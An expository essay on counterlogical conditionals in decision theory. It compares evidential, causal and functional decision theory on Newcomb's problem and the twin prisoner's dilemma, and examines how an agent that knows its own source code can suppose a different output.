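# Counterlogicals in decision theory: reasoning about what would follow if a logical impossibility were true

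## Conditionals, suppositions and three rules for choosing

A counterlogical is a conditional about what would be the case if something logically or mathematically impossible were true, such as "if 7 were even, 8 would be odd". Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences can ever be false or informative. The disagreement matters in practice for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. Suppose an agent knows that it is a deterministic computer program. To compare its options, it has to consider what would happen if the program returned each action. But the program returns only one of them, and the statement that it returns any other is false in the same way as "7 is even".

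### Ordinary and impossible conditionals

Every conditional has an antecedent, the "if" part, and a consequent, the "then" part. Logic textbooks start with the material conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* explains that it is false only when the antecedent is true and the consequent is false. "If Paris is in Spain, the moon is made of cheese" is therefore true because Paris is not in Spain. This reading works well enough in proofs but is useless for weighing options, since it makes "if I step off this roof, I will float" true of everybody who stays on the roof.

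A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something, usually something false, were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts counterfactuals with other conditionals using two sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald seems to have acted alone. A reader assesses the first by keeping the evidence and changing her mind about who killed him, and the second by changing the event and working out what would follow.

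The usual account of when a counterfactual is true goes back to Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Zucchi quotes a rough first version in *Language and logic*, on which a counterfactual is true if its consequent is true in a possible world where the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true because the nearest world with a struck match also has a dry match and oxygen in the room. If we add "in a room without oxygen" to the antecedent, the nearest world is a different one, where the match doesn't light.

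Lewis's version allows several worlds to be equally close. "If A were the case, C would be" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. It is also true, whatever C is, when no possible world contains A. Stalnaker got the same result by adding an absurd world, which Mandelkern (2018) describes as one where every sentence is true, for cases where no possible world contains A.

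That clause has a counterpart in logic called the principle of explosion, by which anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if it is raining, then "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" is true. If it is also not raining, the moon must be made of cheese. Adding a false mathematical statement to axioms that refute it has the same effect, so any sentence can be derived from arithmetic plus "7 is even". *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example of how badly this fits ordinary judgment. If P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That conditional seems sensible, and it seems it would remain so even after somebody proved that P does not equal NP. By explosion, though, the supposition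 would then imply both that the cryptography fails and that it holds.

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* defines a counterpossible as a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent. The antecedent of "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist" is metaphysically impossible because water could not have been a different substance, though no theorem of logic or arithmetic rules it out. The antecedent of "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger" is mathematically impossible. Kocurek reserves "counterlogical" for antecedents that break the laws of logic and uses a separate word for the mathematical cases. Decision theorists use "counterlogical" more broadly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies it to suppositions about what a program does when it provably does something else, so it covers mathematics as well as logic. In this wider sense, the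 Hobbes sentence is a counterlogical, while the water sentence is only a counterpossible. Both are automatically true under the Stalnaker-Lewis account, which some philosophers accept and others regard as a reason to change the account.

### Three ways to suppose an act

An agent that maximizes expected utility scores each act by averaging the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Write $s$ for a state of the world, $o[a,s]$ for the outcome of doing act $a$ in that state, and $u$ for the agent's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. Then

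$$U(a) = \sum_{s} P_a(s)\, u(o[a,s])$$

where $P_a$ stands for the probabilities the agent uses under the supposition that goes with $a$. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory (EDT, CDT and FDT) share this formula and part ways only over $P_a$. Adapting the notation of Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*:

$$\text{EDT:}\quad P_a(s) = P(s \mid \mathrm{Act} = a)$$

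$$\text{CDT:}\quad P_a(s) = P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act} = a))$$

$$\text{FDT:}\quad P_a(s) = P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Alg} = a))$$

An EDT agent conditions on the act $a$, as it would if it learned that it had done $a$. It discards every possibility in which it does something else and rescales the probabilities of the rest: $P(s \mid a) = P(s \text{ and } a)/P(a)$.

CDT replaces conditioning with an intervention, written with the operator $\mathrm{do}$. The operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The agent cuts the arrows that lead into the node for its act, sets that node to $a$, and recomputes the probabilities only of what lies downstream. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) illustrates the difference between conditioning and intervening with an agent who can pick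 up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. On learning that she took the $1, one would guess that she had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *were* to take the $1, she would just end up poorer than if she had taken the $100.

FDT also uses Pearl's operation, but applies it to $\mathrm{Alg}$ instead of the action. $\mathrm{Alg}$ is the output of the agent's decision algorithm, the function from a decision problem to an action that the agent computes. The graph now needs arrows from that node to everything that depends on the function's output, including any other system that computes the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes the approach as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." CDT therefore supposes the same thing as EDT, the agent's action, but uses the same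 operation as FDT.

### Newcomb's problem and the identical copy

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

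An EDT agent treats taking one box as good evidence that the box is full. One-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box. (This assumes that it did not start out certain of what it would do.)

For a CDT agent, intervening on the choice doesn't change the earlier prediction, so the opaque box is full with some probability $p$ whatever the agent does. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p$ and two-boxing $1,000,000p + 1,000$, so two-boxing is better by \$1,000 at every value of $p$. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning and leave the opaque box empty, which is why CDT agents usually get only \$1,000.

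In the FDT agent's graph, arrows run from the algorithm to both the act and the prediction, because the predictor made her forecast by modeling that algorithm. Setting the algorithm's output to "one box" raises the probability of a full box to 0.99, and setting it to "two boxes" lowers that probability to 0.01. One-boxing therefore scores $990,000 and two-boxing scores $11,000, as under EDT.

FDT and EDT disagree in the smoking lesion problem, despite their identical numbers above. The problem imagines a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, though some defenders of EDT have refined versions that avoid this. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because the lesion depends on neither the act nor the algorithm. Levinstein and Soares make the same point with a version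 of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor uses only eye color. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on its algorithm.

The Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy has a similar structure and simpler arithmetic. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, two identical deterministic agents know they are identical and choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

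A CDT agent gives the copy's cooperation a fixed probability $p$. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $2p$ and defecting has one of $3p + (1-p) = 2p + 1$, so the agent defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent that is not already certain of its own choice treats that choice as conclusive evidence of the copy's, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. An FDT agent gets the same values by setting the output of the single algorithm that it and its copy both run. The payoffs 3 and 0 do not enter either calculation, and both agents cooperate.

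Many decision theorists still defend defection here because a defector does better by 1 whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein favor cooperation and point out that the problem does not need a perfect copy. They imagine an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90 percent accuracy. If the programmers play whatever move they predict, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under EDT or FDT, and defecting has one of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

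### Agents that can read their own source code

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He sits outside the game and can work out what any sequence of presses would produce without thinking about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than that environment and made of the same sort of parts, her actions don't enter it through a clean channel, and she can reason about herself as one more piece of it. When Alexei wonders about pressing the other button, he is evaluating the function at another input. Emmy has no such function to evaluate, because her action is one of the facts about her world and there is only one action she takes.

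Now let Emmy be a program with access to her own source code. Programmers can write programs that contain complete descriptions of themselves, using a technique called quining, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that such programs exist. Emmy can have this description without knowing what she will output. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent can represent its own output as a variable whose value it does not yet know.

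The value is nonetheless a mathematical fact. On a given input, each step of a deterministic algorithm determines the next, so "Algorithm A returns *cooperate*" follows from the definition of A, just as 7336 follows from 6288 + 1048 in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. A cosmic ray might make a calculator display some other number, but the calculator would then have failed to compute the sum, which would still be 7336. Likewise, a hardware fault could send the agent's arm toward the second box, but the function the agent was meant to compute has the same value in every possible world.

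FDT's conditionals are the hardest to evaluate. The CDT agent's antecedent, "I take both boxes", may be false, but it could happen. The FDT agent's antecedent, "my algorithm outputs *two boxes*", is impossible if the algorithm in fact outputs *one box*, so the conditional is a counterlogical. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, adds that this holds only if "my algorithm" names one particular function. Someone unsure which function she runs, as nearly all humans are, can suppose that she runs a different one, which is possible. An agent that has read its own code, and is sure it would be running that code whatever it decided, cannot avoid the counterlogical this way.

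Self-knowledge can also cause problems for EDT. An agent that has proved it will not do $a$ gives $a$ probability zero, so the conditional probability it needs becomes 0/0. In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, a program reasons about its own code and takes $5 when it could have had $10.

FDT's proponents acknowledge this gap. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that "there is as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity". Functional similarity is what would link an agent to a predictor that runs only an approximation of it. Both papers manage without such a theory because their authors supply the graph. In Newcomb's problem, someone who already understood the situation drew the arrow from the algorithm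 to the prediction, and the choice was then calculated from the formula. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no comparable method for the other arrows FDT needs and were unsure whether one could exist within Pearl's framework.

They still judged the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since those mathematicians do not know whether the conjecture is false, while an agent that has studied its own code may know exactly what it outputs. Soares and Fallenstein, writing two years earlier, were less confident. They asked which laws of logic an algorithm would break by outputting something other than its actual output, and what would happen to other algorithms as a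 result, but they were not sure that these questions meant anything.

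## What is being supposed: the object that does not exist

Let $f$ be the function that an agent's decision algorithm computes, let $x$ stand for Newcomb's problem, and say that $f(x)$ is "one box". To evaluate taking both boxes, an FDT agent supposes that $f(x)$ is "two boxes". But mathematicians identify a function by its inputs and outputs, so any function that returns "two boxes" at $x$ is a different function from $f$. Identifying the algorithm more finely, by its steps, doesn't help, because the same steps on the same input always give the same output. So no algorithm that returns "two boxes" at $x$ is the agent's algorithm.

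An agent that makes the supposition presumably still has something in mind. It might be picturing another function that resembles $f$, $f$ itself under a different arithmetic, a world where "my algorithm" refers to something else, or a different kind of agent that takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to ask, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?", rather than what would happen if it used a different process. This rules out some of these possibilities but doesn't specify what the agent should picture.

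### Five ways to get a sum wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a different output for the agent's function is no more possible than a world where 6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336. The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five things that inequality could mean. These meanings have different implications for a neighboring sum, 6289 + 1047, which in fact also equals 7336.

| What "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336" describes | Would "6289 + 1047 = 7336" still be true? |
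|---|---|
| The same numbers and the same symbols as now | One can prove it, and also its negation |
| Addition with an exception for 6288 and 1048 | Yes |
| "+" standing for subtraction | No, the answer would be 5242 |
| "1048" naming some other number | Yes |
| Base 16 to the right of the equals sign | No, one would write the answer as 1CA8 |

If 6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336 while all numbers and symbols stay as they are, subtracting 1048 from both sides gives 6288 ≠ 6288. Subtracting 6288 then gives 0 ≠ 0, and adding any number to both sides gives the result that no number equals itself. Making an exception to addition for only this pair of numbers has more limited consequences, but sums then depend on grouping: (6288 + 1) + 1047 is still 7336, while 6288 + (1 + 1047) is not. Changing the notation doesn't change the quantities. If "1048" named a different number, six thousand two hundred and eighty-eight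 pebbles and one thousand and forty-eight pebbles would still make the same total as they do now.

Everyday suppositions are also ambiguous, but people have habits for resolving them. *Change the Subject* (McHugh 2026) discusses two sentences adapted from Nelson Goodman. "If New York City were in Georgia, it would be in the South" sounds true, but "If Georgia included New York City, New York City would be in the South" sounds false, although the two antecedents are logically equivalent. According to McHugh, people tend to vary what the subject refers to and hold the object fixed, when the supposition allows it. They move the city in the first sentence and stretch the state in the second. This habit doesn't help with the sum, because neither 7336 nor the sum of 6288 and 1048 can change its properties.

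We can now replace addition with $f$. Suppose the program calculates, as in Newcomb's problem above, that one-boxing scores 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, and then returns the act with the higher score. For it to return "two boxes" by its own rules, either it must get different scores or 11,000 must be greater than 990,000. An agent that supposes the latter and then compares its options using ordinary arithmetic is relying on a fact it has just supposed to be false. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* speculates that an agent could use the contradictions to find what the algorithm really outputs, by discarding every option whose supposition lets one prove 0 = 1 and keeping the one that is left. But this test doesn't compare payoffs, so it could reveal what an agent is going to do without giving the agent any reason to do it.

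The reading with an exception looks more promising. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) proposes replacing $f$, in every process linked to the agent's decision, with a function $f'$ that has $f'(x) = b$ and is similar to $f$ in ways still to be specified. The resulting world is consistent. Chris_Leong contrasts this with keeping $f$, deducing what follows from $f(x) = b$, and somehow blocking the bad deductions. That approach may be easier to program, but it leaves the contradiction in place.

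The result then depends on which similarities between $f'$ and $f$ are required, and these are still to be specified. An agent might take one box in Newcomb's problem and also cooperate with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To suppose that it takes both boxes, we could choose an $f'$ that differs from $f$ only in Newcomb's problem, so that the agent still cooperates. We could also choose the algorithm of a CDT agent, which takes both boxes and defects. Two-boxing would then score lower partly because of losses in a Prisoner's Dilemma unrelated to Newcomb's problem. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises this difficulty in general terms. If supposing a different output for one problem can alter the output for another, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act elsewhere. Schwarz adds that philosophers understand suppositions about particular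 events at particular times fairly well, but have no good model for supposing something as general as "this function returns $b$", even when what is supposed is possible.

### A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Most people asked to suppose that it is false would go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4, but would give up any trivial rewording of the theorem. But if the theorem is false, there must be numbers that violate it, and the supposition doesn't specify which ones.

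One could supply particular numbers, such as the near miss $9^3 + 10^3 = 12^3$, where the left side is 1729 and the right side is 1728. But this makes 1729 equal to 1728, and so 1 equal to 0, which is the same as reading the wrong sum literally. Any other choice would also fail when multiplied out, usually by a wider margin, and the supposition gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

A reasoner could also spread belief over many candidates, sure that a counterexample exists but doubtful of each one, as with tickets in a lottery. This describes the attitude of a mathematician in 1980 fairly well. It is less stable than it looks, because anyone can test a candidate by multiplying it out. Each test rules out one candidate, and the reasoner has to shift belief to untested ones. With unlimited time, the reasoner would rule out every candidate and have none left to assign any belief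 to.

The third possibility comes from logic. The usual axioms for the whole numbers, Peano arithmetic, are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures with extra, "non-standard" elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. No test by multiplication could rule out a counterexample made up of such elements, because no ordinary numeral names them. But this works only for a statement that the axioms do not prove. If they prove Fermat's theorem, it holds in the larger structures too.

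A supposition about an algorithm's output leaves details open in a similar way. "$f(x)$ is two boxes" amounts to "there is a sequence of steps, following $f$'s rules from $x$, that ends in *two boxes*", but it doesn't specify which sequence. The program might have gone wrong when it read the description of the problem, when it calculated the payoffs, or in the final comparison, and a predictor who simulates the program would see different things in each case. We can pick a faulty step arbitrarily or spread our belief over many. Non-standard numbers don't help here, because the calculation of $f(x)$ is finite and Peano arithmetic proves both what its result is and that it has no other result, so the larger structures agree about it. An agent that reasons about its own output therefore has fewer ways to interpret such a supposition than somebody who reasons about Fermat.

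### Round squares

Philosophers have long argued about how one can say anything true of an object that does not exist, and the round square is a hard case because it could not exist. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong (1853–1920) held that an object has its properties whether or not it exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006), his original theory has an object for every set of properties, so the round square is both round and square. By the same principle, there is an object that is identical to $f$ and returns "two boxes". Bertrand Russell objected that such objects break the law of contradiction, and Meinong answered that the law applies only to what exists.

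If we grant Meinong that, the agent can say that the impossible algorithm is $f$ and that it returns "two boxes", but very little else. Most of Meinong's nonexistent objects are incomplete. The round square, for example, has no particular side length because its description doesn't determine one. Similarly, the description of the impossible algorithm doesn't determine whether a predictor who modeled it would have left the opaque box empty, which is what the agent wanted to find out.

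Russell's own theory does without such objects. On his analysis, "the F is G" means that exactly one thing is F and that it is G. Quine (1948) applies this to "the round square cupola on Berkeley College is pink". The sentence then means that exactly one thing is a round square cupola on Berkeley College and that it is pink. This is false but meaningful, and we can understand it without assuming that there is such a cupola. Quine also argues against the view that contradictory phrases are meaningless. If they were, mathematicians could not prove a claim by supposing its negation and deriving a contradiction. There could also be no general method for telling sense from nonsense, because Alonzo Church had shown that no general method can detect every contradiction.

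This partly answers Soares and Fallenstein's doubt about whether their questions meant anything. "$f(x)$ is two boxes" is a meaningful sentence that happens to be false. But Russell's analysis treats all statements about the missing object alike, so "the cupola is pink" and "the cupola is round" are both false. For people who feel that "the round square is round" ought to be true in some sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the paraphrase that if there were a round square, it would be both round and square. That paraphrase is itself a counterpossible, so it doesn't help anyone who turned to the theory of descriptions to make sense of counterpossibles.

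Berto and Priest (2014), in *Modal Meinongianism and Characterization*, defend a current version of the view that some objects do not exist. On their view, the round square is not round in the actual world. It is round and square only in worlds that match how the thinker represents things, and for contradictory objects these worlds must be impossible. This gives the agent more to work with than Meinong's view did, because a world can contain a predictor and two boxes as well as an algorithm. But which worlds count depends on how the agent represents things, so the agent must already have some view of what the predictor does.

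Critics doubt that modal Meinongianism can tell its objects apart. Quine asked whether the possible fat man in a doorway and the possible bald man in it were one man or two. Connolly (2024), in *Modal Meinongianism doesn’t exist*, argues that the view cannot even rule out that Emma Woodhouse is Batman. One can also ask whether $f$ with a faulty comparison is the same impossible object as $f$ with an exception for Newcomb's problem. It is hard to see what would decide this, and perhaps nothing needs to. Dekker (2025), in *Talk About Things Non-Existent*, builds a formal logic for reasoning about things that exist only according to some story or hypothesis, without granting that there are any such things. If that works, the agent can work out what is true according to its hypothesis without looking for the impossible algorithm.

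### Whatever I run, or this very function

We can read the words "my algorithm" in the hypothesis in two ways. McHugh gives a simpler example of the difference: "If the age of retirement were 65, Alice could retire." Say the actual age is 67. Normally "the age of retirement" means whatever age the law sets in the imagined situation, so we imagine a different law. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, the phrase means the number it actually picks out, 67, so we would have to suppose that 67 is 65.

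Kocurek draws the same distinction for FDT. He treats a decision algorithm as a function that assigns a value to each option $x$ in a decision situation $\Delta$ and recommends the option with the highest value. Let $\delta$ be the function that the agent actually uses, and let $\hat\delta$ stand, in each world, for whichever function the agent uses there. The agent might then suppose either of two things about an option $a$:

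$$D_a:\quad \operatorname{argmax}_x \hat\delta(\Delta, x) = a$$

$$R_a:\quad \operatorname{argmax}_x \delta(\Delta, x) = a$$

$D_a$ is the *de dicto* supposition, "whatever algorithm I run recommends $a$". $D_a$ is possible whenever some algorithm would recommend $a$, because the agent could have run that algorithm. $R_a$ is the *de re* supposition, "this very function recommends $a$", which is impossible unless $\delta$ does recommend $a$. FDT's proponents formulate their theory with $R_a$.

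Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks $D_a$ would arguably give functional decision theorists every verdict they want. In Newcomb's problem, the worlds where the agent's algorithm recommends two boxes are worlds where the predictor studied an algorithm of that sort and probably left the opaque box empty. So one-boxing still comes out ahead, and no one has to suppose anything impossible. $D_a$ also suits people better, because a person's uncertainty about which function she runs ought to affect her expected utilities. It does under $D_a$, but under $R_a$ she would be reasoning about one particular function that may not be hers.

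When does the difference between the two suppositions disappear? Write $P(\cdot \,\|\, A)$ for the probabilities that the agent uses on supposing $A$. Kocurek identifies a condition that he calls Counterfactual Robustness:

$$P(\hat\delta = \delta \,\|\, D_a) = P(\hat\delta = \delta \,\|\, R_a) = 1$$

In words, the agent is certain that it would still be running $\delta$ if whatever it runs recommended $a$, and also if $\delta$ itself recommended $a$.

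Given this condition, the two suppositions lead to the same choice. When the agent supposes $D_a$, it becomes certain of $D_a$. By Robustness it is also certain that $\hat\delta$ is $\delta$, so it can substitute one for the other and become certain of $R_a$. The same reasoning in reverse leads from $R_a$ to $D_a$. Kocurek assumes that if each of two suppositions makes the other certain, they give the same probabilities to everything else. (He also assumes that these probabilities still obey the usual axioms, which is open to dispute when the supposition is impossible.) It follows that $P(s \,\|\, D_a) = P(s \,\|\, R_a)$ for every state $s$, so every act has the same expected utility either way. The *de dicto* wording therefore no longer lets the agent avoid supposing something false about $\delta$, because when it supposes that its algorithm recommends two boxes, it remains certain that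 its algorithm is $\delta$.

People rarely satisfy the condition. Kocurek imagines someone who learns her decision algorithm through years of therapy or a series of brain scans. Another of Kocurek's examples is a decision theorist so convinced by the arguments for a theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. An artificial agent with access to its source code is a more natural case, and FDT's developers had such agents in mind from the start. The developers also tend to discuss what FDT recommends as if the agent already knew that it was running FDT.

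Still, an agent that becomes certain it runs $\delta$ by reading its source code may not satisfy Robustness, which requires it to stay certain under a supposition. People often give up certainties under suppositions. I may know that a match is dry and still consider what would happen if it were wet. A program that knows its code can likewise consider what would have happened if its programmers had written something else. Kocurek notes that Robustness conflicts with a principle discussed by the philosopher Daniel Nolan, according to which every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world is. There are possible worlds where $D_a$ is true, those where the agent runs different code. A robust agent passes over all of them in favor of an impossible one, and it would need a reason to do so.

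### An agent of another kind

Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." There are possible agents who choose A, so this is an ordinary supposition that might be true, and it need not mention an algorithm. Some of these agents may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that should matter. He observes that Yudkowsky and Soares make the FDT agent certain that it follows FDT and hold this fixed under every supposition, without explaining why.

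One possible explanation is that "the kind of agent who chooses A" covers too many agents. Chris_Leong also wants agents to consider other versions of themselves, and gets these versions by having the agent set aside what it knows about how it decides. This works well in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that believes it maximizes utility can consistently picture itself taking the $10 but not the $5. Once it drops that belief, it can picture both choices and compare them.

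But Chris_Leong describes a longer problem, based on a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Whoever takes one box then chooses between \$1,000 and \$2,000, and whoever takes both then chooses between nothing and \$10 million. If the agent has set aside everything about how it decides, the agents who take both boxes include some who then choose nothing, so two-boxing has no definite value. An agent that plans ahead has to know that it will choose sensibly later, which is a good reason to hold some of its self-knowledge fixed, though not obviously all of it. Chris_Leong's solution is for the agent to compare whole policies, each of which settles the later choices together with the first. The supposition "I am the kind of agent who follows this policy" is then specific enough to evaluate and still possible.

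Yudkowsky and Soares have a different objection to suppositions of this kind. They consider a variant of FDT whose agent goes through a list of other functions, asks how well it would do if it implemented each, and copies the best. The agent's real function $d$, which does the searching, is not on the list. They argue that the variant gains nothing, because in Newcomb's problem the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicts $d$ makes the predictions that would fit the other function, so it is again supposing that $d$ behaves differently from how it does.

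This objection seems weak for Newcomb's problem. The predictor studied whichever agent was going to face the boxes. If that agent had run another function, she would have studied that one, and her prediction would have been different for ordinary causal reasons, without $d$ doing anything impossible. The objection has more force in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe elsewhere in the paper, where two species at opposite ends of the universe independently arrive at the same decision theory. If a member of one species supposes that it is another kind of agent, no causal link carries the change to the other species. The agent needs the counterlogical supposition that the function they share has a different output, which would change both species if anything could.

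## Why a full description of agent and world does not say which action is best

Two worlds can have exactly the same history and still differ over which action is best. So an agent with a complete and correct description of its world, including its own source code, and unlimited time to study it may still need a theory of impossible suppositions, because the description does not contain everything true about its options.

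### Two universes with the same history

Let A be an agent, written as a program that returns "left". Let U1 and U2 be universes, written as programs that run A and return its payoff.

```
U1():                            U2():
    if A() = left: return 5          if A() = left: return 5
    else: return 10                  else: return 0
```

Both universes run the agent, compare its answer with "left", find a match and return 5. The last line never runs in either universe. Yet most programmers would say that the agent made a mistake in U1, where going right returns 10, and chose well in U2, where going right returns 0.

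The same things happen in both universes, so what happens in them can't support that judgment. True material conditionals can't support it either. Since A() is not "right", "if A() = right, then U1() = 10" and "if A() = right, then U1() = 0" are both true. In the discussion of Slepnev (2010), *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a reader gave an example in which such conditionals badly mislead an agent. A world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but an adviser says that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies a payoff of 5. An agent that trusts the adviser takes action 2, which makes both of the adviser's statements true.

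One might reply that the last line of each program is part of the description even though it never runs. In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Icard uses a program's structure to represent dependencies, so that one can intervene on the program and run the altered version. If we replaced the call to A in U1 with "right", the program would return 10.

That is the expected answer, but it depends on how the program is written. A programmer who knows that A returns "left" could shorten both universes to "return 5". This short program provably returns the same value as the long ones, but it contains no call to A that we could overwrite.

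*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) gives an example where the call is there but overwriting it misleads. Its version of Newcomb's problem contains two programs, one that makes the agent's choice and one that makes the prediction. They always return the same answer, but their code looks different. If we overwrite only the program labeled as the agent, the prediction stays fixed and taking both boxes looks better by \$1,000. Nesov concludes that the agent should ignore such labels and work out from the code of the whole world how the outcome depends on its decision. But U1 and U2 differ in exactly this dependence, even though the same things happen in both.

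Physical systems can also behave identically while supporting different counterfactuals. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses a resistor connected to either a voltage supply or a current supply. With a 5-ohm resistor, a voltage supply set to 10 volts and a current supply set to 2 amps give the same readings, 10 volts and 2 amps. If we swap in a 10-ohm resistor, the voltage supply drives only 1 amp, while the current supply still drives 2. An engineer can test this by making the swap, but nobody can test what would happen if A returned "right", because a program that returned "right" would not be A.

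### Judging from outside

It still seems obvious that going right yields 10 in U1. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because people always judge a decision problem from outside. People describe the problem first, then supply an agent, and try another if that one does badly. For U1, they would plug in a program that returns "right" and see that the universe returns 10.

Before we can plug in a different agent, though, we have to divide the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". Demski and Garrabrant call making this division most of the work. It is easy in U1, where the code names the agent. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, we have to decide whether the program that makes the prediction also belongs in the hole. If the program stays in the world, a replacement agent that takes both boxes still finds the million, but if we replace the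 program along with the agent, the million disappears. The division therefore determines which choice is better, and an agent inside the world cannot observe where the division lies.

Perhaps there are no correct counterfactuals, and agents just invent them. Demski and Garrabrant take this possibility seriously but think it leaves unexplained how people manage to make decisions. Someone who knows that she will take \$10 rather than \$5 can still ask what would happen if she took the \$5. Her answer may be absurd, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still sees that \$5 is the worse choice. A formal agent, by contrast, can take the \$5, know that it does, and make such absurd predictions about taking the \$10 that it never discovers its mistake.

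### Conditioning on an action with probability zero

As we saw, an agent that is certain it will not do $a$ gets 0/0 when it conditions on $a$. The probability of an outcome $o$ given $a$ is supposed to be the number $x$ for which $x \cdot P(a) = P(o \text{ and } a)$. Both probabilities are zero here, so every $x$ satisfies the equation. An agent sure of going left could therefore treat a payoff of 10 for going right as certain or as impossible without contradicting its other probabilities.

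The chance of a hardware fault can give every action a nonzero probability, as people often point out, but the expected payoffs an agent then calculates may be useless for choosing. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose going left is worth 5, going right is worth 10, and damage from cosmic rays subtracts 50. If the agent goes right only when damaged, its expected payoff conditional on going right is 10 − 50 = −40, so it goes left. The estimate is accurate, since the agent is damaged whenever it goes right. But the damage is a possible cause of going right, and the agent needs to know the effects of going right. Demski and Garrabrant say of a similar case that something has gone wrong if this reasoning is why the agent always goes left.

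### When every payoff has a proof

Slepnev proposed an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I return this action, the world returns that payoff" and takes the action with the highest payoff it finds. The idea builds on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed a year earlier and which is closely related to FDT.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version called proof-based UDT. Its inputs are the code of a universe E, the code of an agent A, a list of actions, and a list of outcomes sorted from best to worst. It starts with the best outcome $o$ and goes through the actions in order. For each action $a$, it asks whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves

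$$A() = a \;\to\; E() = o$$

It returns the first action for which the answer is yes. If there is none, it moves on to the next-best outcome, and if it finds no proof for any outcome, it returns the first action on its list. No real computer could run this, because it needs an oracle that can always determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept that because they want to define the best action, not write a practical program.

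In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, the outcomes from best to worst are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Neither cooperating nor defecting provably leads to 3, because the copy always makes the same move. Cooperating provably leads to 2, so the search returns "cooperate". Nobody has to specify where the copy is, but to build a graph of the kind FDT uses, someone would first have to recognize the copy, even if its code was in another programming language.

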